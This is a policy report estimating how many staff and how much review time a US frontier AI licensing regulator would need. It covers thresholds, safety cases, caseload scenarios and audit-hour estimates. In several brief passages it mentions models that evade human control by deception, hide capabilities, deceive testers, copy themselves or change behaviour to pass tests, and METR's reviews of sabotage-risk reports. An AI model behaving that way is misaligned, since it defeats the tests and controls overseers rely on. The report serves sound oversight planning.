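# How Many Staff and How Much Money a Frontier AI Licensing Regulator Would Need

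## What would a frontier AI licensing regulator do?

A frontier AI licensing regulator is a public body whose approval developers need before training or releasing the most capable AI models. The United States already regulates medicines and aircraft this way. A company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted its evidence, and Boeing may not sell a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for doing the same with AI, uses the term "approval regulation" for rules under which a firm may not market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator has reviewed experiments demonstrating its safety and given approval. The number of staff needed depends on the regulator's legal duties, which differ a good deal between proposals.

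### Which models and which licences

People define "frontier" AI models either by how dangerous they could be or by how they compare with other models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are trained on very broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous models include one that lets a non-expert design and make a biological weapon, and one that evades human control by deception. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, uses the relative definition in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, where frontier models are those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

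The choice of definition affects the regulator's workload. As Toner and Fist point out in their account of a series of expert workshops, older models drop out of a relative frontier as the field advances. A definition based on a fixed level of danger eventually covers models far behind the state of the art, so the regulator's caseload could grow every year even if the number of leading companies never changed.

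Several proposals set thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later repealed, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP (single arithmetic operations). *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, would require a licence from 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of that. Toner and Fist warn that any such threshold gives developers a reason to use creative accounting to stay just under it.

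A regulator could license data centres, the training of models, their release, and the businesses that build on them. Anderljung and colleagues distinguish a licence to develop a model from a licence to deploy it widely. They think a deployment licence alone may be inadequate for models that could do large-scale harm, since thieves can steal a model before its release and developers use models internally long before the public does. They also thought, in 2023, that licensing the models of that time could be excessive. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, adds a licence for data centres. In his example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would apply for one licence to train a model in one of them and another to release the finished model. ControlAI would license data centres above a certain speed, training runs, and businesses that build applications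 on a licensed model, with automatic approval for applications that closely resemble ones already approved. Licences for these businesses could easily outnumber all the others, since far more companies build on frontier models than train them.

A single model can require several decisions. *Certified Safe* proposes that the regulator first authorise training, after checking the developer's security measures and its forecast of what the model will be able to do. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. The developer then carries out the experiments and the regulator verifies them. If it is satisfied, the regulator issues a document setting out the legal conditions of use and the developer's duties after release. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that statutes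 cover large developers instead of particular models. The regulator would then organise its work by company, and a new release would not necessarily require a new case.

### Who has to prove what

As of October 2026 the United States has no licensing statute for AI models. A robust regime for tracking and licensing them would almost certainly require new legislation, according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024), and Congress has yet to pass any federal AI law (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). Much of what lawmakers are discussing is a power to block models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft of this sort, and *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International) describes another in the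 House, the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft that the developer Anthropic has circulated, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model poses an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

Under a licensing system, a developer has to make the case for a model before releasing it, so every release creates work for the regulator's staff. If the government instead has only a power to block releases, a developer can release a model unless the government makes a case against it, and staff have work mainly when something looks wrong.

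The Center for American Progress argues that the executive branch has improvised something close to a licence. President Trump disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models in an order of June 2, 2026. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls that took two Anthropic models out of public use. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials approved it in July. The administration has not published the framework it applies, so outsiders cannot tell how much review took place.

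In a proper licensing system the developer would usually make its case in a document called a safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, for the claim that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. It has four parts:

- objectives, which state what "safe enough" means. The sketch in the paper treats a risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths is one in ten million or higher.
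- arguments, which break the objective into smaller claims. An early safety case would probably argue inability: the model cannot do serious harm even if someone tries to make it.
- evidence for each claim, such as test results, reports from outside testers and expert judgement.
- scope, which covers who will have access to the model, with which safeguards, and for how long the argument holds.

The reviewer assumes that the system is unsafe unless the argument for its safety is convincing. Regulators of nuclear plants, petrochemical installations and railways already work this way, and must approve a safety case before they grant a licence.

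The alternative is a set of specific rules, such as a list of tests that every developer must run. Checking compliance with rules is cheap, but writing good rules and keeping them current is not. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to cost the regulator less to set up but to take more resources to review, because each case is different and the reviewer has to exercise judgement. They still favour safety cases for frontier AI, arguing that nobody yet knows which rules would be adequate, that the developers hold most of the expertise, and that there are few developers. So the approach that seems to suit the technology best also needs the most reviewers per application.

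### The work that needs staff

A licensing regulator would do more than review applications. The table lists its main functions, what determines the amount of work in each, and whether an AI institute does it now. An AI institute here means a government body that tests and studies models but doesn't license them, such as the UK AI Security Institute.

| Function | What the staff do | What makes the work grow | Does an AI institute do it? |
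|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Set safety objectives, publish guidance on acceptable evidence, revise both | Pace of technical change | In part: research and advice, no binding rules |
| Reviewing applications | Read safety cases, question developers, decide | Number of releases | No |
| Testing models | Run or repeat tests for dangerous capabilities | Number of releases and of risks covered | Yes |
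| Supervising developers between decisions | Inspect security, check licence conditions, read monitoring data | Number of developers | No |
| Handling incidents | Take reports, investigate, order restrictions or a recall | Number of models in use | No power to order anything |
| Enforcement and appeals | Impose fines, withdraw licences, defend decisions | Number of disputes | No |
| Administration | Hiring, finance, computing, security | Size of the whole body | Yes, for its own staff |

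The institutes are furthest along in testing. *Certified Safe* notes that the first goal of the US AI Safety Institute, as it was called in 2024, was research that included testing and evaluating increasingly capable models, which is close to what a licensing body would need to check a developer's claims. ControlAI would turn the same institute into a regulator by adding permanent statutory authority, licences, binding standards, and a board that could order a model to be shut down. Fees from the companies would fund this regulator at least partly, as they do the FDA.

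The work of supervision and incident response is easy to underestimate because it continues after the regulator issues a licence. Anderljung and colleagues mention powers to demand information, inspect sites, require audits and make companies report serious accidents, all of which need staff to use them. *Certified Safe* recommends that the regulator be able to recall a model, much as the FAA grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX in 2024 until inspectors had checked the aircraft.

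The regulator could also face a lot of legal work. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines the lawsuits that approval rules for AI might face in the United States under the First Amendment, the Fourteenth Amendment and administrative law. Buhl and colleagues suggest an appeals process or regular audits of the review body. They also point out that safety cases will contain trade secrets and other sensitive material, so the regulator needs staff who can store them securely.

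### Collecting evidence and judging it

The number of staff a regulator needs depends above all on who collects the evidence. This work involves running tests, inspections and interviews to establish the facts about a model or developer. Judging is the separate task of reading that evidence and deciding whether it supports the safety claim.

Suppose a developer claims that its new model gives a novice no real help in making a biological weapon, and submits a report of a trial in which some novices worked with the model and others worked without it. A biologist and a testing specialist at the regulator would read the report and judge whether the tasks resembled the work of making a weapon, whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's full ability, and whether the results support the claim. If the regulator collected the evidence itself, it would also have to design the tasks,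 recruit the novices, arrange access to the model, run the trial and write it up.

Buhl and colleagues take a middle position. They say reviewers should assess the relevance and strength of all the evidence and verify selected pieces of it, for instance by reproducing a few of the developer's tests. *Certified Safe* puts more emphasis on judging the evidence. It suggests that applicants could handle much of the process, with automated tests from the more trusted developers, so that only the regulator's senior decision makers would need rare technical skills. Anthropic's draft bill would have independent evaluators collect the evidence. They would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

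A regulator would probably have to collect some of the evidence itself, though how much is an open question. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no independent private market for this kind of checking exists yet, so the government must do it first and hand it over gradually, if at all. The group adds that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises in the past two years. Buhl and colleagues also worry that a model may change its behaviour to pass a test. A reviewer who only reads reports would have trouble noticing this.

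### The basic formula

Two units make the estimates comparable. A full-time equivalent (FTE) is the work of one person employed full time. A person-month is one person's full-time work for a month, here 150 hours. The number of reviewers then follows from three quantities:

**review staff = (reviewable releases per year × person-months per review) ÷ working months per person**

A reviewable release is a new model, or a significant update to one, that needs a decision from the regulator. Each person has fewer than twelve working months a year because of leave, training and meetings. The regulator's total staff consists of review staff, supervision staff (who also handle incidents), legal staff (who also write rules and handle enforcement and appeals) and support staff.

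To illustrate with invented numbers, a regulator that reviews 20 releases a year, at 12 person-months per review and 10 working months per person, needs 20 × 12 ÷ 10 = 24 reviewers. If it collects much of the evidence itself and each review takes 36 person-months, it needs 72 reviewers for the same 20 releases.

The number of releases that need review also depends partly on how much change a safety case allows for. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a safety case covers a year of improvements in how people prompt and equip the model, and further training using up to about a tenth of the original compute. A developer that exceeds that margin must prepare a new case. A wider margin means fewer reviews but lets developers make more changes that no one has checked.

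The formula also gives an average, but applications do not arrive evenly. If the law requires a decision within two months, a 12-person-month review needs six people at once. Four applications in the same week would occupy all 24 reviewers, and a fifth would have to wait.

### Why a shortage of staff matters more under licensing

A shortage of staff at a licensing regulator delays every applicant, because none can proceed without a decision. An ordinary inspectorate with the same shortage carries out fewer inspections, and businesses keep operating. Lawmakers can prevent delays by setting a deadline for decisions, but then the shortage leads to approval by default. The American drug law of 1938 gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster.

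Delay would hurt AI developers more than it hurts drug companies. *Certified Safe* reports that the FDA's median review time for a new drug fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. It also says no lead in frontier AI lasts longer than a year, so an 11-month review would use up nearly all of even the longest lead. Smith lists expertise, money and computing power among the things a licensing body needs, and suggests that speed may matter most.

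A regulator can also have enough staff but too little expertise. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that if a regulator knows much less than the companies it oversees, the risk of regulatory capture rises (the regulator comes to serve the industry) and meaningful enforcement declines. Toner and Fist gave government agencies' lack of capacity as one reason it was too early to require licences for training models. They proposed starting with a simple register of models, around which expertise could grow.

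Buhl and colleagues made the same point about safety cases in 2024. They say a core lesson from other industries is the need for a capable review body, because errors and confirmation bias otherwise get into the documents. One of their sources is the official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. They expect governments may have to pay higher salaries than usual to attract people from the private sector, and they advise new review bodies to start by giving feedback and take on decision-making later.

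Neither paper gives a number of staff when raising this concern. *Certified Safe* presents the concern as less serious, because training a frontier model costs so much that few applications should be under way at once, so a small workforce might be enough. That argument holds only while there are few developers and releases.

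## How many developers and models would it have to cover?

The thresholds in California's and the European Union's frontier AI laws cover from about five developers to more than thirty. Neither law requires a licence, but a licensing statute could borrow any of these thresholds. The number of releases is harder to estimate because it depends on whether the regulator reviews each new generation of models, every update, or also models that the public never sees.

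### Five developers or twelve

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has the narrowest scope. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 FLOP, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). "Large frontier developers", those with yearly revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. To address opposition, legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million and removed coverage of models below the compute threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says the law affects "only a handful" of companies.

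Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, name OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers that California and EU law govern. Meta is a likely fifth, since its revenue is far above the threshold and it would need only one training run over 10^26 FLOP to be covered. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, probably adds few developers, if any. Kodama and Chen consider it so similar to the California law that they don't discuss it separately.

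The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model trained with 10^25 FLOP or more poses "systemic risk". Any company with such a model on the EU market must meet the resulting safety duties unless the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these models, grants a waiver. Under the Act's *Article 52*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model does not belong in the category, and can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new evidence. The Commission can also designate models itself. Deciding who is covered therefore takes some staff time before anyone reviews a safety case.

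The same article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, obliges the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, has made an outside count. It identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP, in a list that runs to mid-2025. They come from twelve developers:

| Developer | Models on the list |
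|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 |
| Google | 6 |
| Anthropic | 5 |
| Meta, xAI, Mistral, Zhipu, Inflection | 2 each |
| ByteDance, Nvidia, Huawei, Aramco | 1 each |

Seven of the twelve are American and three are Chinese (Zhipu, ByteDance and Huawei). Mistral is French and Aramco is Saudi.

The count of twelve developers is uncertain. Few developers publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimated many of the values from benchmark scores, which is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Five of the twelve (Mistral, Inflection, Nvidia, Huawei and Aramco) are included only because of models within that factor of the threshold, although for some of them Epoch AI had better evidence than benchmark scores. Without these five, the count would be seven. The count could also be too low, because Epoch AI names 22 more models that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out. A regulator would face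 less uncertainty because it could require developers to disclose their training compute.

### What happened when the EU cast a wider net

The AI Act also has a much broader category, general-purpose models. As a rough test, the European Commission's *General FAQ* includes models that were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, images or video. A model with about a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) would typically qualify, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Developers of general-purpose models must keep documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, but the safety duties apply only to the systemic-risk group.

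This brings in organisations not usually considered frontier developers. The five published summaries reviewed in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) include one from Hugging Face for SmolLM and one from Swiss AI for Apertus.

The AI Office's first use of its formal powers gives an idea of how many developers a regulator would have to cover. The office sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to August 24, 2026. The powers had taken effect on August 2, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

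Accounts differ on what the figure of 30 covers. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The requests about safety, security and outside testing went to an undisclosed group that included developers of some of the most advanced models. The requests about copyright and training data alone went to more than 30 companies, according to Mondaq. The Commission's statement of September 1, as reported in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026), gave more than 30 as the total for both subjects. The Commission named no recipients at first, but in October its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, told the news agency dpa that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026).

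On either reading, the wider category contains at least two and a half times as many companies as Epoch AI counts in the narrower one, and six times as many as the California law covers. If Mondaq is right, the true ratio is higher, because the copyright requests went only to companies that had neither published a training-data summary nor joined the office's informal compliance talks. Any companies that had done either would add to the 30.

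As the compute threshold falls, the number of models covered grows faster than the number of companies. In May 2025 at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), about ten times as many as Epoch AI lists above 10^25. An office can send much the same letter to 30 companies, but it would have to decide each of 324 licence applications individually. This is a good reason for a licensing law to stay well above the EU's lower threshold.

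### What counts as a new model

If a developer releases a large model and improves it four times over the next year with further training, the regulator might have one case or five, depending on whether each improved version counts as a new case.

Under the EU's guidelines it has one model. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that anything the original provider builds on the same large pre-training run (the first and longest stage of training, on very broad data) is part of the same model's life and "never a new model". The provider's duties last for that whole life, so the law still covers the updates, but the regulator doesn't open a new file for them. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires a published report for each new frontier model and each substantially modified version, which in this example could mean five reports.

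A licensing regulator that adopted the EU's rule would receive far fewer applications, but it might miss the releases that matter most. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that capabilities were starting to come from "reasoning" methods applied after pre-training, and that laws built around pre-training compute would miss them. He based this partly on the claim that gains from pre-training were running out, which others already disputed. But a licensing rule would have this problem whenever an update made a model much more capable, even if bigger pre-training runs still helped.

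Epoch AI's list shows how hard it is to count models. Epoch AI's policy is not to count variants of one base model separately, yet it gives OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 their own entries. It thinks both were probably built on an existing frontier model, but it lacked the information to say which.

A regulator could review important updates without reviewing all of them. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, calls for outside evaluators to test each new model unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a model already assessed. A licensing law could include the same exception. The regulator's staff would still have to check that the developer had used it honestly, but that would take less work than a full review.

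A regulator could also get involved before release. The EU's duties begin with the pre-training run. SB 53 applies as soon as a developer starts training a large enough model, and it makes large developers send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. With five large developers, that comes to 20 summaries a year, none of which needs approval. If a developer needed permission to train a model, to use it internally and to release it, each new model would require three decisions instead of one.

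### A year of releases under three triggers

The table below combines these choices, using assumed release rates rather than a tally of the companies' announcements for 2026. In it, the five leading developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) each release two new flagships a year, a flagship being a company's most capable model from a new training run. Each has six reviewable releases a year once significant updates and smaller models are included. Every other developer has three reviewable releases a year, including one flagship. The last column adds two decisions for each flagship, one before training and one before internal use.

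| Developers covered | New flagships only | Every new model and significant update | The same, plus training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 leading developers | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 12 developers above 10^25 FLOP | 17 | 51 | 85 |
| 20, including open-weight developers close behind | 25 | 75 | 125 |

In the middle row, the five leading developers have two flagships each and the other seven have one each, which makes 17. With six reviewable releases for each leading developer and three for each of the others, there are 51 releases. Two early decisions for each flagship add 34, for a total of 85.

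Two figures from Epoch AI suggest that 17 flagships a year is about right. Its list has 33 models from GPT-4 in March 2023 to mid-2025, an average of nearly 15 a year. In May 2025, it projected that the total number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP would rise from about 10 at the start of 2026 to about 30 a year later, which implies about 20 new ones in 2026. That projection counts each training run once, however many versions the developer makes from it. It is also very uncertain, ranging from a total of 10 such models by 2027 in the conservative scenario to 80 in the aggressive one.

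There is less evidence to check the other columns against, and their figures depend heavily on how often the leading companies update their models. If each of the five companies had a reviewable release every month, the 51 in the middle row would become 81.

These figures leave out models already on the market when the law takes effect. The AI Act gives providers of models released before August 2, 2025 until August 2027 to comply. Without a similar transition period, a licensing regulator would start with a backlog of dozens of models, probably at least two years' worth of flagships.

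### Open-weight developers a few months behind

Compute thresholds can miss several Chinese companies that release open-weight models, publishing the parameters so that anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI tested its estimation method on models whose compute it knew, including DeepSeek-v2, at 10^24 FLOP, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Both were below the EU's threshold, and neither company has a model among the 33.

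To cover companies like these, a law would need a lower threshold or a test of what a model can do. The Commission could apply such a test through its power to designate models. The table includes an assumed eight developers added this way, which raises the number of reviewable releases from 51 to 75. Eight is a guess, and it could be too low if Caputo is right, because more developers will reach the frontier if they can do so without the very largest training runs.

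Open weights also let other people modify a model, which could in principle create an unlimited number of new ones. The EU limits this by treating a company that modifies somebody else's model as the provider of a new one only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which Epoch AI puts at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25, more than Mistral used to train its first Large model. Few companies will use that much, so modified models would add little to the caseload under a similar rule.

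It's less clear what a licence could achieve when a foreign developer publishes a model's weights. A national regulator can refuse the developer permission, but once the weights are on the internet, it can act only against the companies that host or sell the model in its own country. Those companies might then be the licence applicants, and there could be many for each model.

### Why the numbers grow

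The calculation roughly reflects conditions in 2026, and the workload would grow if the threshold stayed fixed. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6 times a year. At that rate, a run that set the record would be a tenth the size of the largest run about eighteen months later. The total number of notable models above 10^26 FLOP rises from about 30 at the start of 2027 to 235 by 2030, an average of nearly 70 new models a year. In the conservative scenario, the average over the same period is about 17 a year.

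A relative threshold, raised along with the frontier, could instead let the regulator stay about the same size for years. In its median scenario, Epoch AI projects that 11 notable models in 2030 will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Working back at the projected growth of 11% a year gives about 7 in 2026. The drawback is that models with capabilities that were alarming in 2026 would need no approval in 2030, when many more companies could make them. Even a moving threshold does not guarantee a small caseload. In the aggressive scenario, in which many companies train at the frontier, 56 models a year use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

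### Low, middle and high workloads

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP, plus open-weight developers close behind |
| What needs a decision | New flagships | Every new model and significant update | The same, plus training and internal use |
| Developers | 5 | 12 | 20 |
| Reviewable releases per year | 10 | about 50 | 75 |
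| Decisions before release, per year | none | none | 50 |
| Total decisions per year | 10 | about 50 | 125 |

The number of decisions depends more on which releases trigger a review than on how many developers are covered. With twelve developers, going from flagships alone to the broadest trigger multiplies the decisions by five, from 17 to 85. Going from five developers to twenty, with every significant update needing review, multiplies them by two and a half, from 30 to 75. Adding developers has less effect because the leading companies release so many more models than the rest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list. A legislature that wanted a small regulator would reduce the workload more by exempting minor updates than by exempting smaller companies.

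The work of supervising developers between decisions grows with the number of companies. It would increase about fourfold from the low case to the high case, while the number of decisions would increase more than twelvefold.

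## How many hours does it take to review one safety case?

The fullest public estimate implies that judging the evidence on one frontier model takes about 700 to 3,600 hours, or 8,000 to 69,000 hours in total if the regulator also runs every test itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, collected the underlying figures from eleven experts, who were mostly guessing about work that nobody was yet doing on that scale. The best-documented real reviews since then fit the 700 to 3,600 hour range reasonably well, although the reviewers did not publish their hours.

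### The worksheet

Stein and colleagues mainly asked who should audit AI developers, and compared the arrangements in nine other regulated areas, including aviation and medical software. They also estimated how many staff a public body would need. They scaled existing regulators' staff numbers by industry revenue, then checked the result against a second estimate built from individual tasks.

The second estimate comes from a worksheet that splits the audit of one model into 21 tasks under four headings: governance (how the company manages risk), data (what the model learned from), evaluation of the model, and cybersecurity. Each heading includes some tasks for collecting evidence, one for judging it, and one for managing the project.

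The researchers sent the worksheet to people who work on AI audits and asked how many staff each task needs, for how many weeks, and with what access to the model. Eleven people replied. Three worked at AI developers, three in regulators' audit teams, three at non-profits that audit AI, and two at universities.

Each figure is an 80% interval, a range that should contain the true value four times out of five. One set of figures covers audits as they were in early 2024. The other covers audits one to three years later if "criticality" is high, meaning that the possible harm is large and uncertain, the information is sensitive, and the developer's claims are costly to verify. A frontier licence would probably fit that description, and late 2026 is within the period, so the second set applies here.

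The worksheet covers one model or one "significant update", but its examples of updates, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Claude 2 to Claude 3, are new flagships. In the middle workload, only 17 of about 50 reviewable releases a year are flagships, so these figures are probably too high for most of the regulator's decisions.

### Adding up the tasks

The table combines a few small tasks to save space. In the last column, the low figure is the smallest team size multiplied by the shortest time, and the high figure is the largest team size multiplied by the longest time, with a month treated as four weeks.

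| Task | Staff and time | Person-months |
|---|---|---|
| **Collecting evidence** | | |
| Governance: quality and risk management | 1–3 people for 2–8 weeks, and 1–2 people for 1–4 weeks | 0.75–8 |
| Data: documentation and analysis | 1 person for 1–4 months on each | 2–8 |
| Model: technical documentation | 1–2 people for a month | 1–2 |
| Model: benchmarks, automated and by hand | 1–3 people and 2–5 people, for a week each | 0.75–2 |
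| Model: red-teaming by experts | 10–100 people for a month | 10–100 |
| Model: drawing out hidden capabilities and tendencies | 10–100 people for a month | 10–100 |
| Model: studies of how people use it | 10–100 people for a month | 10–100 |
| Model: effects on society | 10–100 people for a month | 10–100 |
| Cybersecurity: attack and response tests | 2–5 people for a month | 2–5 |
| *Subtotal* | | *46.5–425* |
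| **Judging evidence** | | |
| Governance | 1 person for 1–2 weeks | 0.25–0.5 |
| Data | 1 person for 1–2 weeks | 0.25–0.5 |
| Model | 3–20 people for a month | 3–20 |
| Cybersecurity | 1–3 people for a month | 1–3 |
| *Subtotal* | | *4.5–24* |
| **Project management, all four headings** | 0.5–5 people per heading, for 2–4 weeks | 3.25–8 |
| **Total** | | **54.25–457** |

The table leaves out one minor governance task, updating the documents after the audit. In early 2024 it took less than one full-time person for a week or two.

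Four kinds of testing account for 40 of the 54 person-months in the low estimate and 400 of the 457 in the high estimate. In expert red-teaming, specialists in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons spend a long time testing the model for specific dangerous abilities. Engineers also look for hidden capabilities by giving the model extra tools or examining its internals, for instance to find out whether it can copy itself to other computers or deceive its testers. Studies of how the model is used include behavioural experiments with people, and work on its social effects includes pilot studies and simulations.

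The top of the range, 100 people working for a month on one kind of test, makes sense only for a regulator that tests for many threats in depth. Elsewhere in the paper, Stein and colleagues assume that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. At that rate, 100 people could cover about eight threats at once.

A licence concerned only with catastrophic risk wouldn't need all this work. The total would fall to about 42 to 348 person-months without the research on social effects and the data audit, which includes a check for copyright infringement. The studies of use are harder to drop, because they probably include trials of whether a model helps novices make a biological weapon.

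### Judging without testing

Judging a safety case takes 4.5 to 24 person-months, or 675 to 3,600 hours at 150 hours a month. Most of that time is spent reading all the evidence from the model evaluations and making recommendations. A regulator that ran no tests would still have to hold meetings, interview the developer's staff and keep track of documents, so its total should also include some of the project management time.

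The next table shows how the figure changes with the regulator's role. The third row roughly follows Buhl and colleagues' middle position on safety cases, in which reviewers reproduce a few of the developer's tests. The one-tenth share is an assumption.

| What the regulator does | Person-months per model | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the evidence | 4.5–24 | 700–3,600 |
| Judges it and manages the process | 8–32 | 1,200–4,800 |
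| Also repeats a tenth of the evidence collection | 12–75 | 1,900–11,200 |
| Instead runs all the expert red-teaming and tests for hidden capabilities | 28–232 | 4,200–34,800 |
| Does everything | 54–457 | 8,100–68,600 |

The fourth row is closest to what Stein and colleagues recommend. They want public bodies to be directly involved in the most sensitive model tests, especially those that require access to a model's internals. Private auditors could handle governance, most security checks and standard benchmarks, under public supervision.

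Each step down the table adds more to the upper figure than to the lower one, because the experts were far less sure how much work testing would take than how much judging would take. Their range for each big test spans a factor of ten, compared with about five for judging. A legislature that gives the regulator a duty to test therefore makes the regulator bigger and its size much harder to predict.

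### Why the true range is narrower

Adding the low ends together and the high ends together exaggerates the uncertainty. If the chance outside an 80% interval is split evenly between the two sides, there is a 10% chance that the true figure is below the range. For the four big tests to take 40 person-months or less in total, the figures for all four would usually have to be very low. If the effort each test took were independent of the others, the chance of all four taking 10 person-months or less would be one in 10,000.

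Suppose that each of the four tests has a 10% chance of taking less than 10 person-months and a 10% chance of taking more than 100, with a lognormal distribution (a lopsided one, in which large overruns are more likely than equally large underruns). If the amounts of labor the four tests need are independent, the 80% range for their sum is roughly 90 to 320 person-months, compared with 40 to 400 from adding the four low figures and the four high figures. The range for the whole audit becomes roughly 120 to 350.

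The hours needed for different parts of the review probably aren't fully independent. A model that is good at hiding its abilities would make several tests harder, and a developer that is slow to give access would delay all of them. If the hours rose and fell together perfectly, simple addition would give the right range. The true range is likely to be between that one and the range that assumes full independence.

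This correction makes little difference to judging, because one task accounts for most of the total. The range narrows from 4.5–24 person-months to about 5.5–23. The middle of the range is about 10 person-months, or 1,500 hours.

### How far to trust eleven answers

Stein and colleagues call their capacity estimates "initial, rough approximations", with good reason. They had only eleven respondents for a question on which experts might differ by a factor of ten. The respondents sent a mixture of numbers and comments, and the description of the method gives no rule for turning these into one range per task. A single cautious or ambitious respondent could have moved the ends of a range a long way.

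Six of the eleven worked for regulators or non-profits that carry out audits, and these employers would benefit if governments concluded that audits need many people. The three at AI developers may have preferred smaller audits, since a bigger audit means a longer wait. The paper doesn't break down the answers by employer, so readers can't tell whether these biases cancelled out.

The figures also depend heavily on how thorough an audit should be. The same worksheet lists less than 6 person-months in total for judging in early 2024, and fewer than five people for a month for studying how people use a model. The high-criticality figures for those studies are 10 to 100 people. Stein and colleagues say the worksheet covers both current and "ideal" resources, so the larger figures are closer to a recommendation than a forecast. A regulator with a tight budget could do a much smaller audit.

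Respondents stressed that the time needed varies with whether the testing infrastructure is ready, how new the capability is, and how deeply the auditors look into each risk. Their answers on how long it takes to set up and interpret tests differed widely, especially for new methods and high-risk subjects.

Another problem is that the worksheet assumes everyone works full time for the whole period. Most of the large tasks are fixed at one month, and only the team size varies. In practice, a biologist may work for two days and then wait a week for the developer to answer a question. The true cost is lower than the worksheet's estimate if she can work on another review in the meantime, but not if she has to stay available. A regulator also can't hire 20 people for one month, so it would have to keep specialists on its payroll or contract with outside experts.

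### What real reviews took

METR, a California non-profit that tests frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, which are much like safety cases. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1, acting on its own, does something that contributes to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the same risk for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) considers whether that model could automate dangerous research.

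The reviews give start and finish dates but mention only "a small team", with no headcount or hours. The hours can't be estimated from a price either, because METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. The dates do allow a rough upper limit on the time each full-time team member could have spent.

| Review | Start | Finish | Weeks | Most time per full-time reviewer |
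|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, Opus 4 and 4.1 | August 20, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | 10 | 2.5 person-months |
| Sabotage, Opus 4.6 | February 11, 2026 | March 4, 2026 | 3 | 0.75 person-months |
| Automated research, Opus 4.6 | March 6, 2026 | April 27, 2026 | 7.5 | 1.9 person-months |

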